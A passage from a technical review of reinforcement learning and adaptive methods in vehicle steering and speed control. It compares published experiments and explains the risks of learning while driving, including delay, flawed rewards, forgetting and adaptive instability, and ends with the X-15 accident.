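| Chosen by PPO | 0.035 | 0.38 | 27 |
| Chosen by PPO with solver guidance | 0.034 | 0.33 | 43 |

The guided version also uses derivatives of the MPC's solution, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the next command. With them, it needed up to 71% less simulated driving to match PPO's best result.

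The improvement in tracking is large, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from varying the weights. The researchers trained the networks on the same mixture of path error, speed error and smoothness that they used to score them. Fixed weights found by an automatic search on that score would have been a stronger baseline than weights chosen by an expert. PPO's penalty nearly doubled when the researchers removed the road preview from the network's input, which is some evidence that anticipation matters.

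The MPC applies its own limits on steering, acceleration and combined tyre force whatever weights the network picks. It has no limit at the track edge, though, so weights that put too little emphasis on path error could let the car leave the track. The same MPC drove real full-size race cars in 2025, but hand-written rules chose the weights. The versions with learned weight selection have driven only in simulation.

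### comma.ai's steering experiments

A controller's parameters can also be tuned before the drive, without a neural network. Openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance program, chooses a sideways acceleration, then uses a low-level controller to convert it into steering-wheel torque. The company blames its classical controllers for noticeable faults in the driving. On the Chevrolet Bolt EUV, for example, torque and sideways acceleration are not proportional, so a controller that treats them as proportional steers poorly.

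To find something better, comma.ai set up a public contest in which programs steer a simulated car. The simulator is a GPT-style network that predicts the car's next sideways acceleration, with some randomness, from its recent history. The cost, which should be as low as possible, is

$$\text{cost} = 50 \times \text{tracking error} + \text{jerk},$$

where the tracking error is 100 times the mean squared error in sideways acceleration and the jerk term penalises abrupt changes in it. A PID controller scores about 85.

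The company's researchers first tried a toy problem, pushing a cart left or right to follow a moving target. PPO learned it in under a second, while CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, took about 500 times as long. PPO still did well when they added noise, limits on the commands and a penalty for abrupt changes. On the steering simulator, it improved during training but never reached good values. The researchers suspect the simulator's noise is the cause, because each random prediction feeds into the next, which makes the errors at successive steps related.

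CMA-ES draws sets of parameters at random, scores each set on whole drives and moves the search towards the best ones, without tracing results back to individual commands. It found good PID gains for the steering simulator in under ten minutes. The researchers then used it to tune six parameters of a custom feedback controller, which reached a cost of 48.0, their best result. The search produced a better classical controller, and an engineer can inspect its six tuned parameters.

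*the last question* (2026), a programmer's account of a later entry trained with PPO, reports a cost of 42.2 over 5,000 simulated drives, lower than comma.ai's 48.0. The network first learned to imitate a PID controller and then improved through PPO. The scores are the programmer's own and may not cover the same drives as comma.ai's. However, the choice of drives seems to have a smaller effect than the 5.8-point gap, since the same policy scored 40.7 on a set of 100.

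For months, PPO had made the imitated controller worse, partly because the reward was wrong. It omitted the factor of 50, miscalculated the jerk term by a factor of 100, and scored each command by the car's acceleration before the command had taken effect. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that PPO can't solve a problem. It also helped that the network controlled the change in steering instead of the steering itself, much as the successful policy on the 1:8-scale car controlled the change in wheel speed. The programmer also compared ten attempts at each drive, so that a command did not score well merely because the drive was easy.

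Simulator noise accounts for about 30 of the policy's remaining 42 points of cost, which fell to 10 or 11 with the noise switched off. Lower costs are possible because the simulator repeats the same random numbers on each drive. The programmer reached 18.3 with a search that used those numbers in advance, but did not submit it because it wasn't really a controller.

The six-parameter controller achieved about 86% of PPO's improvement over PID, a large share for a controller that is much easier to analyse. Neither result shows how the controllers would steer a real car.

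### Learning the path and keeping the tracker

*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* describes a policy that guides a real car without sending it commands. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich trained the policy on a simple vehicle model whose tyres don't slip, then trained a second network to predict the next four seconds of the policy's driving. On the road, a virtual car follows these predictions, and the real car follows about 0.1 seconds behind. A Stanley controller steers the real car, and a simple feedback law adjusts its speed. The virtual car waits for a step if the real car falls too far behind, and moves two steps at once if the real car overtakes it.

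The researchers tested this on a full-size car over 1.9 km of paved test track, at up to 11 m/s (40 km/h). The car strayed sideways from the virtual car's path by 2.9 cm on average and 18.5 cm at most. These figures measure how well the Stanley controller followed the path, not how good the path was. The researchers didn't test the policy's direct commands on the car, so the study doesn't show how much the arrangement helped.

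Other software can check a predicted path for collisions before the car drives it. If the network stops working, the car could also brake along the last valid path. Braking to a stop from 11 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 2.2 seconds, well within the four seconds of prediction. However, this approach does not improve the low-level controller. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when the real car behaves very differently from the virtual one, as in a drift. A Stanley controller also recovered from few of the simulated skids described earlier.

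### Which arrangement is best?

The experiments used different cars and tasks, so their gains can't rank the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Performance | Ease of analysis | What remains if the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Real 1:8-scale car: average lap 0.6% faster than MPC | Hard, since the network is the controller | Nothing without a separate backup |
| Learned correction | Real 1:10-scale car: 5% faster than pure pursuit | Easier if engineers treat the correction as a bounded disturbance | Pure pursuit, if software removes the correction |
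| Blending | Linear simulation: 40% less path error than MPC | Depends on the network's share | MPC, if software gives it full weight |
| Learned tuning | Detailed simulation: largest path error 0.38 m, against 1.50 m | The MPC's limits stay in place, but changing weights complicate a stability proof | MPC with fixed weights |
| Learned planning | Real full-size car: 2.9 cm average path error, no baseline | Software can check the path first, and the tracker is conventional | The tracker and the last valid path |

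The entries in the last column depend on something detecting the failure. Detection is easy when the network stops responding, but harder when it keeps returning plausible commands that are wrong for the road.

For ordinary driving, the best use of learning in low-level control seems to be tuning the classical controller. This can improve tracking considerably while the controller's limits stay in place, and engineers can return to fixed weights at any time. The case for direct control by a network is strongest in a skid, where the classical command may be wrong and a small correction can't turn it into full counter-steer. But a network with enough authority to apply full counter-steer could also steer a car into a skid, so the choice depends on how reliably the software can detect when the network should take over.

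## Can a car learn to drive better while it is driving?

Most of the policies described so far were fully trained before the car set off. A frozen policy, whose weights no longer change once it is in the car, outputs the same commands for the same measurements whether the tyres are new or worn, even though worn tyres respond differently. *Adaptive Planning and Control with Time-Varying Tire Models for Autonomous Racing* (2024) lists tyre wear as one reason the numbers that describe a race car's sideways slip may change over time. A controller that kept learning could adjust to such changes and correct mistakes that came from its simulator.

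### What changes, and how fast

"Learning from real-time feedback" can mean three things. In the table, $x_t$ is the car's state, $u_t$ the command, $\theta$ the policy's weights and $\phi$ the parameters of the vehicle model $f$.

| Form of learning | Source of the command | What changes on the road | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-vehicle policy learning | $u_t = \pi_{\theta_t}(x_t)$ | The policy's weights | Minutes to hours |
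| Online model learning | $u_t = \text{MPC}(x_t;\, f_{\phi_t})$ | The vehicle model | Seconds to minutes |
| Frozen policy with memory | $u_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, x_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, \dots)$ | Only the stored measurements | Fractions of a second to seconds |

The car stores each step in a replay buffer, as in SAC. A training program uses this buffer to update the policy's weights and sends the new weights to the program that drives. Learning this way is slow because the car has to explore by trying bad commands as well as good ones.

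A vehicle model can learn without a reward. It predicts the car's next motion, and a moment later the sensors measure the actual motion. The software adjusts the model to reduce the difference, and the MPC plans its next commands with the adjusted model.

A frozen policy with memory receives recent as well as current measurements and commands. If the car has just turned less than it would have on asphalt with the same steering, the policy can detect that the road is slippery and give gentler commands. It learns to do this beforehand, by training on many simulated surfaces. It can react quickly, but it is likely to react correctly only in conditions similar to those in training.

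### Early trials on real cars

Policy learning on real vehicles is older than most of the simulator-based work. In *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007) taught a robot car to steer in less than 20 minutes of driving, without a simulator or a vehicle model. Their algorithm, neural fitted Q iteration, trained a network to estimate the return of each command. *Data Efficient RL*, a page on Riedmiller's research, attributes the method's efficiency to heavy reuse of stored driving data. Riedmiller and his colleagues presented the result as a step towards competitive use of such methods, not as a better steering controller.

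In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues trained a car to follow a lane using images from a single camera. They used deep deterministic policy gradients, an off-policy method related to SAC, and did all the computing on board. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. According to NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes*, the team first found suitable settings for the algorithm in a simple simulator, then trained the policy on a private road.

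FastRLAP (Stachowicz and colleagues, 2023) extended on-vehicle learning to racing. A small car learned to drive a course from camera images in about 20 minutes, at up to 4.5 m/s, while an external workstation computed the policy updates. The network that processed the images had been trained beforehand. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody had compared FastRLAP with the best classical racing controllers. They also describe a trial by Evans and colleagues in which a scale car learned within 10 minutes under a supervising program, but could not exceed 2 m/s and had to stop every 20 steps to update its policy.

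### Twenty minutes of practice on a race track

Hildisch and colleagues made the missing comparison on a real 1:10-scale car. They used a learned correction, as in the RLPP experiments described earlier, but trained it entirely on the car's computer, without a simulator or a graphics processor. In most tests, the classical controller was the version of pure pursuit that uses a table of tyre behaviour. The network could change this controller's steering by up to 0.15 radians (about 9°) and its speed by −0.5 to +2 m/s.

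Two programs ran side by side, so the car could keep moving while it learned. One drove the car, adding a correction ten times a second. The other trained a copy of the policy with SAC, updating it 32 times a second, and sent the new weights to the driving program once a second. The reward was progress along the race line, with a penalty for leaving the track.

The classical controller also retrieved the car, which a human would otherwise have had to do. If the centre of the rear axle left the track, or the car pointed too far from the direction of the race line, the software switched the correction off. The classical controller then steered the car back to within 10 cm of the line, and the network resumed a second later. The permitted angle grew after each successful lap and shrank after each departure from the track.

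The researchers trained three policies from scratch for each combination of track and tyres. Each policy trained for one battery charge, which lasted 20 to 33 minutes. The finished policy then drove until it had completed 20 laps without leaving the track. The table gives average laps across the three policies and their total departures from the track.

| Real 1:10-scale car | MPC (s) | Pursuit with tyre table (s) | With learned correction (s) | Departures with correction |
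|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track, standard tyres | 11.95 | 10.50 | 9.56 | 2 |
| First track, slippery tyres | 13.25 | 13.45 | 12.50 | 1 |
| Second track, standard tyres | 10.04 | 8.62 | 7.97 | 6 |

The correction made the average lap 7 to 9% faster than pursuit alone. On the first track with standard tyres, the fastest lap with the correction was 9.26 seconds, compared with 10.41 for pursuit and 11.86 for the MPC. Beating this MPC means little, because with standard tyres it was about 15% slower than a much simpler controller. Pursuit is the better baseline, and it never left the track in these tests. The learned controller sometimes did, so part of its advantage may come from driving with a smaller margin, although most of its departures only clipped a corner slightly.

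Training on the real car seems to have helped. Hildisch and colleagues trained a correction to ordinary pure pursuit on the real car, and it cut the average lap from 12.13 to 10.46 seconds, or 14%. The correction that Ghignone and colleagues trained in a simulator gained only about 5% over ordinary pure pursuit. The tracks differed, so the two gains are only roughly comparable.

The classical controller mainly saved training time. A policy driving without it averaged 12.33 seconds per lap after 29 minutes of training, much slower than pursuit with the tyre table. After 82 minutes it averaged 9.97 seconds and was 5% faster than pursuit. It left the track four times before completing its 20 clean laps.

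These figures describe the finished policies. Hildisch and colleagues did not count how often the car left the track during training, when exploration presumably makes departures more frequent. They name reducing those departures as a goal for later work.

Much of what the policies learned was specific to the track. Of the three policies trained on the first track, one beat pursuit on the second without further training, but the researchers had to stop the other two because they kept leaving the track. Another battery charge of practice fixed this, and the average lap fell to 7.93 seconds. At about ten seconds a lap, 20 minutes of training is about 120 laps of the same circuit. A road car rarely gets to practise a bend that often, so this result is weak evidence on whether a road car could improve on roads it has not seen.

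### Learning from crashes without a human to reset the car

Hildisch and colleagues' method requires a map and a race line. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a 1:10-scale car without either. Its policy received distances from a laser scanner, the yaw rate, the wheel speed and its own recent commands. After a collision, a hand-designed controller reversed the car away from the wall at no more than 1 m/s, then returned control to the policy. People only had to place the car on the track and change its batteries.

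The researchers used TD-MPC2, an off-policy algorithm that learns both a small model of the car's behaviour and a critic. It plans three steps ahead with the model and relies on the critic for everything after that. Their contribution concerns how the critic values a crash. Training programs usually treat a crash as the end of the drive, so the critic's target is only the reward at that moment, $y = r$. But this car would be driving again within seconds. ReBound therefore uses

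$$y = r + \gamma^{L}\max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state after the recovery and $L$ is the number of steps until the policy drives again.

In simulation, a recovery took 38 steps on average, or just under two seconds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 39$, the target keeps $0.99^{39}$, or about 68%, of the value of driving on. The usual target keeps none of it, which makes a policy avoid the fast lines close to the walls. Counting the recovery as a single step would keep 99%, but policies trained this way drove so aggressively that every simulated test run ended in a collision. ReBound also subtracts the average reward from the reward at each step to keep the critic's estimates from becoming unstable. It needed both changes to work well in simulation.

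On the real car, the researchers trained one policy with each version of TD-MPC2 on a slippery indoor track 13 m long. They compared the policies with MPPI, a form of MPC that samples thousands of possible command sequences and favours the best ones. They report speeds instead of lap times.

| Real 1:10-scale car | Average speed, continuing after collisions (m/s) | Average speed until the first collision (m/s) |
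|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| TD-MPC2, crash ends the drive | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| TD-MPC2 with ReBound | 2.00 | 2.01 |

At 2 m/s, a lap of this track takes about 6.5 seconds. The MPPI controller was a weak baseline because its vehicle model assumed that the tyres don't slip, although the floor was very slippery. The two versions of TD-MPC2 make a fairer comparison, but each was trained only once, so luck could account for some of the gap.

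ReBound also took much longer to train than the 20 minutes Hildisch and colleagues needed. Training lasted 900 episodes, each ending after 25 seconds or once the car had recovered from a collision. That allows up to about six hours of driving, plus pauses for the computer to update the policy. Scores rose substantially only after about 600 episodes, so the car probably hit the walls hundreds of times before it drove well.

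Even then it was not reliable. On a second track 40 m long, after up to 600 further episodes of training, the car averaged 20.5 m per test run, about half a lap. A full 25-second run at its average speed would have covered 48 m, so many of the runs must have ended in a collision. MPPI averaged 5.6 m per run.

ReBound's way of penalizing crashes suits a small car driving between soft walls. The explicit penalty for hitting a wall at 2 m/s equals the reward for half a second of driving at that speed, and beyond that the car loses only the time it takes to recover. On a road, a car could not recover from most serious crashes and continue learning.

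### Updating the model and keeping the MPC

Replacing a crude tyre formula with a model learned from data can improve an MPC considerably, even if the learning happens before the drive. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023) describes such a model for a customised Toyota Supra. According to UT Austin's *Our ICRA 2023 outstanding paper award finalist highlighted by IEEE Spectrum Weekly*, less than three minutes of driving data was enough for the full-size car to drift at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). It followed its path four times as accurately as with the benchmark tyre model.

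The Toyota Research Institute's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) updated the model while the car was moving. It used a neural network model of a nearly unmodified Lexus LC 500 inside an MPC. Earlier controllers with physics-based models had been unable to complete the drift tests on this car. Changing the tyres made the original model less accurate, but the MPC could still start and hold a drift because the model adapted during the run. Djeumou and colleagues had found that a frozen policy trained with one type of tyre often spun an LC 500 on another. The experiments were separate, but they suggest that a changed tyre is easier to handle when the controller has an explicit model to correct.

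A common way to make such updates fast is to change only the last layer of the network. The prediction for one quantity, such as the yaw rate, is

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = h(x_k,u_k) + \theta_k^\top \varphi(x_k,u_k),$$

in which $h$ is an ordinary single-track model and $\varphi$ is a set of features that the network learned beforehand. Here $\theta_k$ holds the last-layer weights, perhaps 16 numbers. When the next measurement arrives, the software computes

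$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + K_k\,(x_{k+1} - \hat{x}_{k+1}).$$

The gain $K_k$ is large for features whose estimates are still uncertain and shrinks as data accumulates. The update takes a few matrix operations, so it can easily run ten times a second.

However, fast updates may still come too late. In one test, an MPC with a model of this kind had to start a drift in a full-size Supra without the handbrake. With live updates alone, the car eventually followed its path accurately, but it travelled more than 150 m before the drift was under way, and a car rarely has that much room in an emergency. When the model had learned beforehand from two special 4.5-second runs, the car started the drift smoothly.

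In those two runs, the software chose the commands that would reveal the most about the car, so the car accelerated hard and steered both ways but did not drift. A second test, on a figure-of-eight path with live updates switched off, showed how much the choice of data matters. After learning from 4.5 seconds of driving roughly straight ahead, the MPC lost the drift at the first change of direction. After learning from the two earlier runs, it completed the figure in all three attempts.

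The result fits the tyre curves described earlier, since gentle driving gives little information about where grip ends. This limits all three forms of learning. A car that has driven calmly onto a sheet of ice has no recent measurements from which a model update or a memory could infer the new grip limit.

### Recognising the road without changing any weights

The most convincing recent test of adaptation by memory on full-size cars also kept the MPC. In *One Model to Drift Them All*, Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them in steps until they look like its training data. Image generators use the same technique, but this network produces parameters for a vehicle model instead of pixels. Recent measurements from the car guide the refinement, so the parameters fit the current car and road, and the MPC plans with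 them. When the tyres or the road change, the network produces different parameters, although its weights stay fixed.

The training data came from a variety of unlabelled driving conditions, so the network had to learn to recognise the differences from the vehicle's motion. In extensive tests, the same network allowed both a Supra and a Lexus LC 500 to drift on different tyres and in varying road conditions. It matched models built for one task and outperformed them in conditions absent from the training data.

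This is evidence for the inference step, not for a reinforcement-learning policy with memory, because an optimiser still chose the commands. A policy could use the same information, and ReBound's policy does to a small extent. It receives the last three observations, which cover about a tenth of a second, because a single observation does not show how the car is moving. That is long enough to detect the start of a slide, but too short to build up an estimate of the road's friction over several bends.

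With fixed weights, a few seconds of misleading measurements can produce bad commands only until those measurements drop out of the memory, whereas a weight update can carry the error into later driving. Fixed weights also let engineers test the same network that will be on the road.

### What kept the trials safe

Kendall and colleagues had a safety driver on board. NVIDIA quotes them as saying that the automation disengaged as soon as the driver touched the brake, throttle or steering, or pressed the emergency stop. Each takeover protected the car and also stopped the policy from earning more reward, so the driver was also teaching the policy.

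Software took over this role on the scale cars, and the surroundings made it easy. The track used by Hildisch and colleagues had a run-off area, which gave the classical controller room to bring the car back. Honda and colleagues enclosed their courses with flexible hoses and limited the speed to 3 m/s. A car's behaviour at low speed is relatively easy to model, so they could rely on a hand-designed controller for recovery.

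The full-size drifting cars went much faster, but learning changed only their vehicle model. In the Supra tests with live updates, the MPC's limits on steering, engine torque and distance from the path stayed in force throughout. None of these trials combined a full-size car, high speed and a policy whose weights were changing as it drove. Automatic rescue would also be much harder in that case, because a conventional controller would have to take over a car that might already be sliding.

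## Why is learning from live feedback dangerous?

A car that learns while it drives has two feedback loops. The control loop gives the commands, and the learning loop uses their results to change how the control loop behaves. An error in the control loop can cause a crash, and one in the learning loop can make every later command worse, including those that collect data for the next update.

According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists developed RL mostly in simulators, which allow millions of trials and often impose no limits on stability or safety. Control engineers worked on physical machines and put stability before optimality. A car that learns on the road applies methods developed mostly in simulation to a physical machine that must stay stable while it learns.

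### Exploration near the limit of grip

When a car is driving straight, a sudden change in steering angle changes the slip angle of the front tyres by almost the same amount. Suppose the learner explores by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2° to the steering. If a tyre starts to slide at a slip angle of 6° on asphalt, about one command in 370 exceeds the limit. On snow, where the same tyre slides at about 2°, nearly one command in three does. The steering's lag smooths out an isolated spike, but not a new command that the policy tries for half a second.

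A controller for an uncertain system has to probe the system to learn about it, but too much probing degrades control. The controller also has to be cautious to stay stable, which impairs learning if taken too far. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control. The conflict is worse in cars because the most informative commands are those closest to the handling limit.

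The usual remedy is to limit exploration. Hildisch and colleagues allowed their network to change the steering by at most 9°, which suited a scale car with a run-off area but is more than many tyres can use, even on asphalt. A road car would need a limit that shrinks as friction falls, and friction is not known in advance. Another remedy is to learn only what the task requires. Vernade and colleagues note that many adaptive controllers track their target well this way, without identifying the whole system. But a controller that learns only what calm driving requires will not have learned how to handle a skid.

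### Delay

Designers can avoid much of the exploration on the road by training in a simulator first, but a small error in the simulator's timing can then choose the wrong controller. Let $x$ be a car's distance from its path in a simplified model, and $u$ the steering command:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + 0.5\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = -k\,x(t)$$

Without steering, the error grows by 20% a step. Steering with gain $k$ multiplies the error by $1.2 - 0.5k$ at each step. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, so gains between 0.4 and 4.4 are stable. A gain of 2.4 makes the factor zero and removes the error in one step.

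Now suppose that the command acts on the previous measurement, so that $u(t) = -k\,x(t-1)$. The error then follows

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) - 0.5k\,x(t-1).$$

Substituting $x(t) = z^t$ gives $z^2 - 1.2z + 0.5k = 0$, and the error dies away only if both roots have magnitude below 1. Their product is $0.5k$, so the gain has to stay below 2. The lower limit is still 0.4. At $k = 2.4$ the roots are complex, with magnitude $\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.095$, so the car swings from side to side and the swings grow by about 9.5% a step. If the last two measurements were both 10 cm, the car is 12 cm off on the other side after two steps, 20 cm off on the original side after six, and 27 cm off on the other side after nine.

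A learner rewarded for small errors in a delay-free simulator chooses a gain of 2.4, because no other gain does better there. With the delay, the best gain is 0.72, which eventually shrinks the error by about 40% a step. Training in the delay-free simulator would not select 0.72, because it removes only 16% of the error a step there. Further learning on the car could correct the gain, but only after the car had driven with 2.4, which makes it swerve.

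Delay can also disrupt learning directly. If a command takes effect one step late, the reward that follows it partly reflects the previous command. One entrant in the comma.ai steering contest lost months to a reward with this timing error. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the "MIT rule", an adaptation method from 1958, could become unstable when controller adjustments lagged far enough behind error measurements.

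The remedy is to simulate the delay and let the policy see its own recent commands. In the example, the controller can use its last command to work out where the car is now, and apply the original gain to that prediction:

$$u(t) = -2.4\,\big[1.2\,x(t-1) + 0.5\,u(t-1)\big]$$

This again removes the error in one step if the model is right and the delay is exactly one step. The policy on the 1:8-scale car took its own latest commands as input for the same reason. If the delay varies from cycle to cycle, no fixed formula compensates for it exactly, so designers also have to vary the delay in training.

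### Wrong rewards and driver interventions

A learner can only improve what its reward measures. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for reward functions, applied them to published rewards for driving, and found near-universal flaws. These rewards are hard to design partly because driving has several conflicting objectives, and the right balance between them depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings (*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

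A simple reward function can favour a policy that crashes. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 1,000 points for a crash. A policy that crashes once every 2,000 km gains a net 1,000 points over that distance, so it scores better than a parked car. For a policy that crashes once every million kilometres to score worse than a parked car, the penalty would have to exceed a million points. But a single car would almost never experience that penalty, so its critic would have to estimate a huge loss from almost no data.

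The reward also depends on sensors. If the software calculates progress from wheel speed, wheelspin on ice increases the reward, so the learner may learn to press the accelerator harder. In a simulator, engineers can see this behaviour and correct the reward before anyone drives the car, but with live learning it first appears on the road.

In the trial by Kendall and colleagues, a driver's intervention cut off the reward. Drivers react to dangers that no reward formula covers, but their takeovers are an ambiguous signal. If the policy gives ten commands a second and the driver needs a second to react, the takeover comes ten commands after the mistake. The critic can eventually learn to link the two, but only after many takeovers. It is also unknown what would have happened without the takeover, so a nervous driver teaches the car to avoid safe manoeuvres.

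The lack of a takeover is an even less reliable sign of safety. A bend taken at 95% of the available grip can feel smooth, so the driver may not take over and the policy loses no reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers but may still drive dangerously.

Before using a reward on a car, engineers can calculate it for recorded drives and check that dangerous drives score lower than safe ones. Drivers can record why they took over, and engineers can spread the penalty for a takeover over the seconds before it. It is safer still to have engineers review each takeover instead of letting it change the weights automatically. This is slower than live learning, but learning quickly is of little use when the signal is wrong.

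### Roads that change faster than the weights

On a sudden patch of ice, even correct feedback arrives too late to help. A controller running at 100 Hz collects 70 samples during a 0.7-second recovery, and at 20 m/s the car travels 14 m in that time. The scale car of Hildisch and colleagues received new weights only once a second, so the whole recovery could fit between two updates. The 70 samples also come from a single slide, so they show what happened after one sequence of commands but not what would have happened after others.

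Faster updates create a different problem. Consider a learner with only one number to find, the friction coefficient, and suppose that it receives a noisy measurement $m_t$ of this number at every step. This is much easier than updating a policy. A simple rule is

$$\hat{\mu}_{t+1} = \hat{\mu}_t + g\,(m_t - \hat{\mu}_t),$$

where $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the estimate and $g$ sets the learning speed. If the road changes from $\mu = 0.9$ to 0.3 and $g = 0.01$, the estimate after 70 samples is still about 0.6, twice the true value. With $g = 0.1$, the estimate covers 90% of the change within 22 samples. But about 23% of the measurement noise now passes into the estimate, compared with 7% at the slower setting, so the controller also reacts to changes in the road that aren't there.

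Adaptation can be fast when there is little to learn. Vernade and colleagues simulated a simple moving joint whose damping suddenly fell to a hundredth of its original value, and an adaptive controller quickly retuned its three gains. But the simulation had no disturbances, and the controller's structure exactly matched the joint's. A policy network has thousands of weights, and its structure doesn't match the system it controls in this way.

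In practice, the controller must be able to handle ice before the car reaches it. This can be done with a frozen policy that has memory, or with an MPC whose model has only a few parameters to update. Weight updates are better suited to slow changes such as tyre wear.

### Forgetting rare situations

A policy trained to handle skids in a simulator can lose that ability after months of learning from ordinary driving. The same weights produce the commands for all situations, so an update that makes motorway driving smoother also slightly changes the commands in a skid. If the new data contain no skids, further training won't correct the change.

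A replay buffer only delays forgetting. If it holds a million records and the car adds 100 a second, it covers less than three hours of driving. A 0.7-second skid leaves 70 records, which the program overwrites once new driving has filled the buffer. Even while they remain, only about one in 56 random batches of 256 records contains any of them. The critic's estimates for skids can also drift, so the program may not detect that the policy has become worse.

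The usual remedy is to store rare events separately and include some in every batch. Engineers can also penalise changes to the policy's commands during rare events, or test each new version on a set of simulated emergencies before the car uses it. Stored events are of limited help because they record the results of the old policy's commands. If the new policy would steer differently, the critic must estimate the outcome. Tests can cover only the emergencies that someone thought to include.

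### Instability caused by the adaptation itself

Adaptive control is the older branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs. In a common design, the controller compares the machine's output with that of a reference model, an equation for the desired response. It then changes each gain $\theta$ according to

$$\dot{\theta} = -\gamma\, e\, w,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the two outputs, $w$ is the signal that the gain multiplies, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved such controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the machine, including in effect how many lags separate a command from its result.

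Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can happen when this assumption is slightly wrong. Their simulated machine was

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229},$$

in which $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The adaptive controller allowed for the slow first factor but not for the second, a fast and well-damped response of the kind that an actuator might add. Its command was $u = k_y y + k_r r$, with $y$ the measured output and $r$ the target.

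In one run the target was constant, and a small oscillation of about 1.3 cycles per second disturbed the output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but the gain $k_y$ kept drifting until the system became unstable. The adaptation rule causes this drift because the ripple appears in both $e$ and $w$. The product of a ripple with itself is positive on average, so the rule pushes the gain in the same direction on every cycle.

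The simulated machine has a limit that the designer's model lacks. Let $K = -k_y$ be the strength of the feedback. With the first factor alone, the loop is stable however large $K$ becomes. With both factors, its behaviour depends on the roots of

$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0,$$

and the standard stability test requires $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458K$, or $K$ below about 17. The simulation began at 0.65, so the gain could grow to 26 times its starting value before the loop failed. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. Half the ripple takes four times as long, but a persistent ripple of any size eventually causes instability.

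A constant target makes the drift possible. To hold the output at the target, the two gains only have to satisfy $k_y + k_r = 0.5$. The pairs (−0.65, 1.15) and (−20, 20.5) both do. While the output stays constant, both pairs give the same command, so the error cannot show which is better. But the second pair is unstable because its $K$ is above 17.

During a quiet period, when the data vary little, the controller's gains can drift until the control loop begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides varied data, which the controller uses to find good gains again. The loop then goes quiet and the gains start to drift again. Engineers call this cycle bursting. A long, straight motorway gives a car's controller similarly uninformative data.

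Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. Their argument was partly heuristic, and some of their simulations with a varying target stayed stable. But they showed that a proof of stability can fail when the designer leaves a fast response out of the model, and every real car has such responses.

### The X-15 accident

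The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, and one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the effectiveness of the control surfaces varied widely during a flight, and that the designers wanted the aircraft to respond to the pilot in the same way throughout. The controller therefore raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size. Over 65 flights this worked well in many respects. The aircraft responded almost identically across most flight conditions, and it was easier to handle during re-entry than the two with conventional fixed-gain controllers. But pilots rated the fixed-gain aircraft about as highly, except in phases where the airflow exerted little pressure.

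The method treated oscillation as a sign that the gain was too high, but electrical noise looked like oscillation, so the controller lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. Large commands also saturated the electronics, which hid the real oscillation from the part that adjusted the gain, so the gain rose further. On two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll as a result.

The X-15 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only fatal flight accident up to then in a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) describes the sequence of events. An experiment's motor produced electrical arcing, which disturbed the controls and instruments. The aircraft drifted off its heading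 and entered a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives the altitude at that point as 230,000 feet (70 km). The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at full speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

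Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations. They also blame untested equipment and a ground crew that continued the mission despite clear warnings. The oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the adaptive controller off when he took manual control. The accident therefore does not show that adaptation alone destroys aircraft. The controller also followed a fixed rule and did not learn from a reward.

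Saturation is the part of the X-15 case that applies to cars. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when pitch commands used up their movement, none was left for roll. A tyre at its handling limit has the same problem with braking and cornering. If a learner responds to the remaining error by raising the gain, it will do so just when more steering has stopped helping. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes a later type of adaptive controller designed to account for actuator limits. For tyres, the corresponding limit depends on the road.

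### Which remedies carry over to neural policies?

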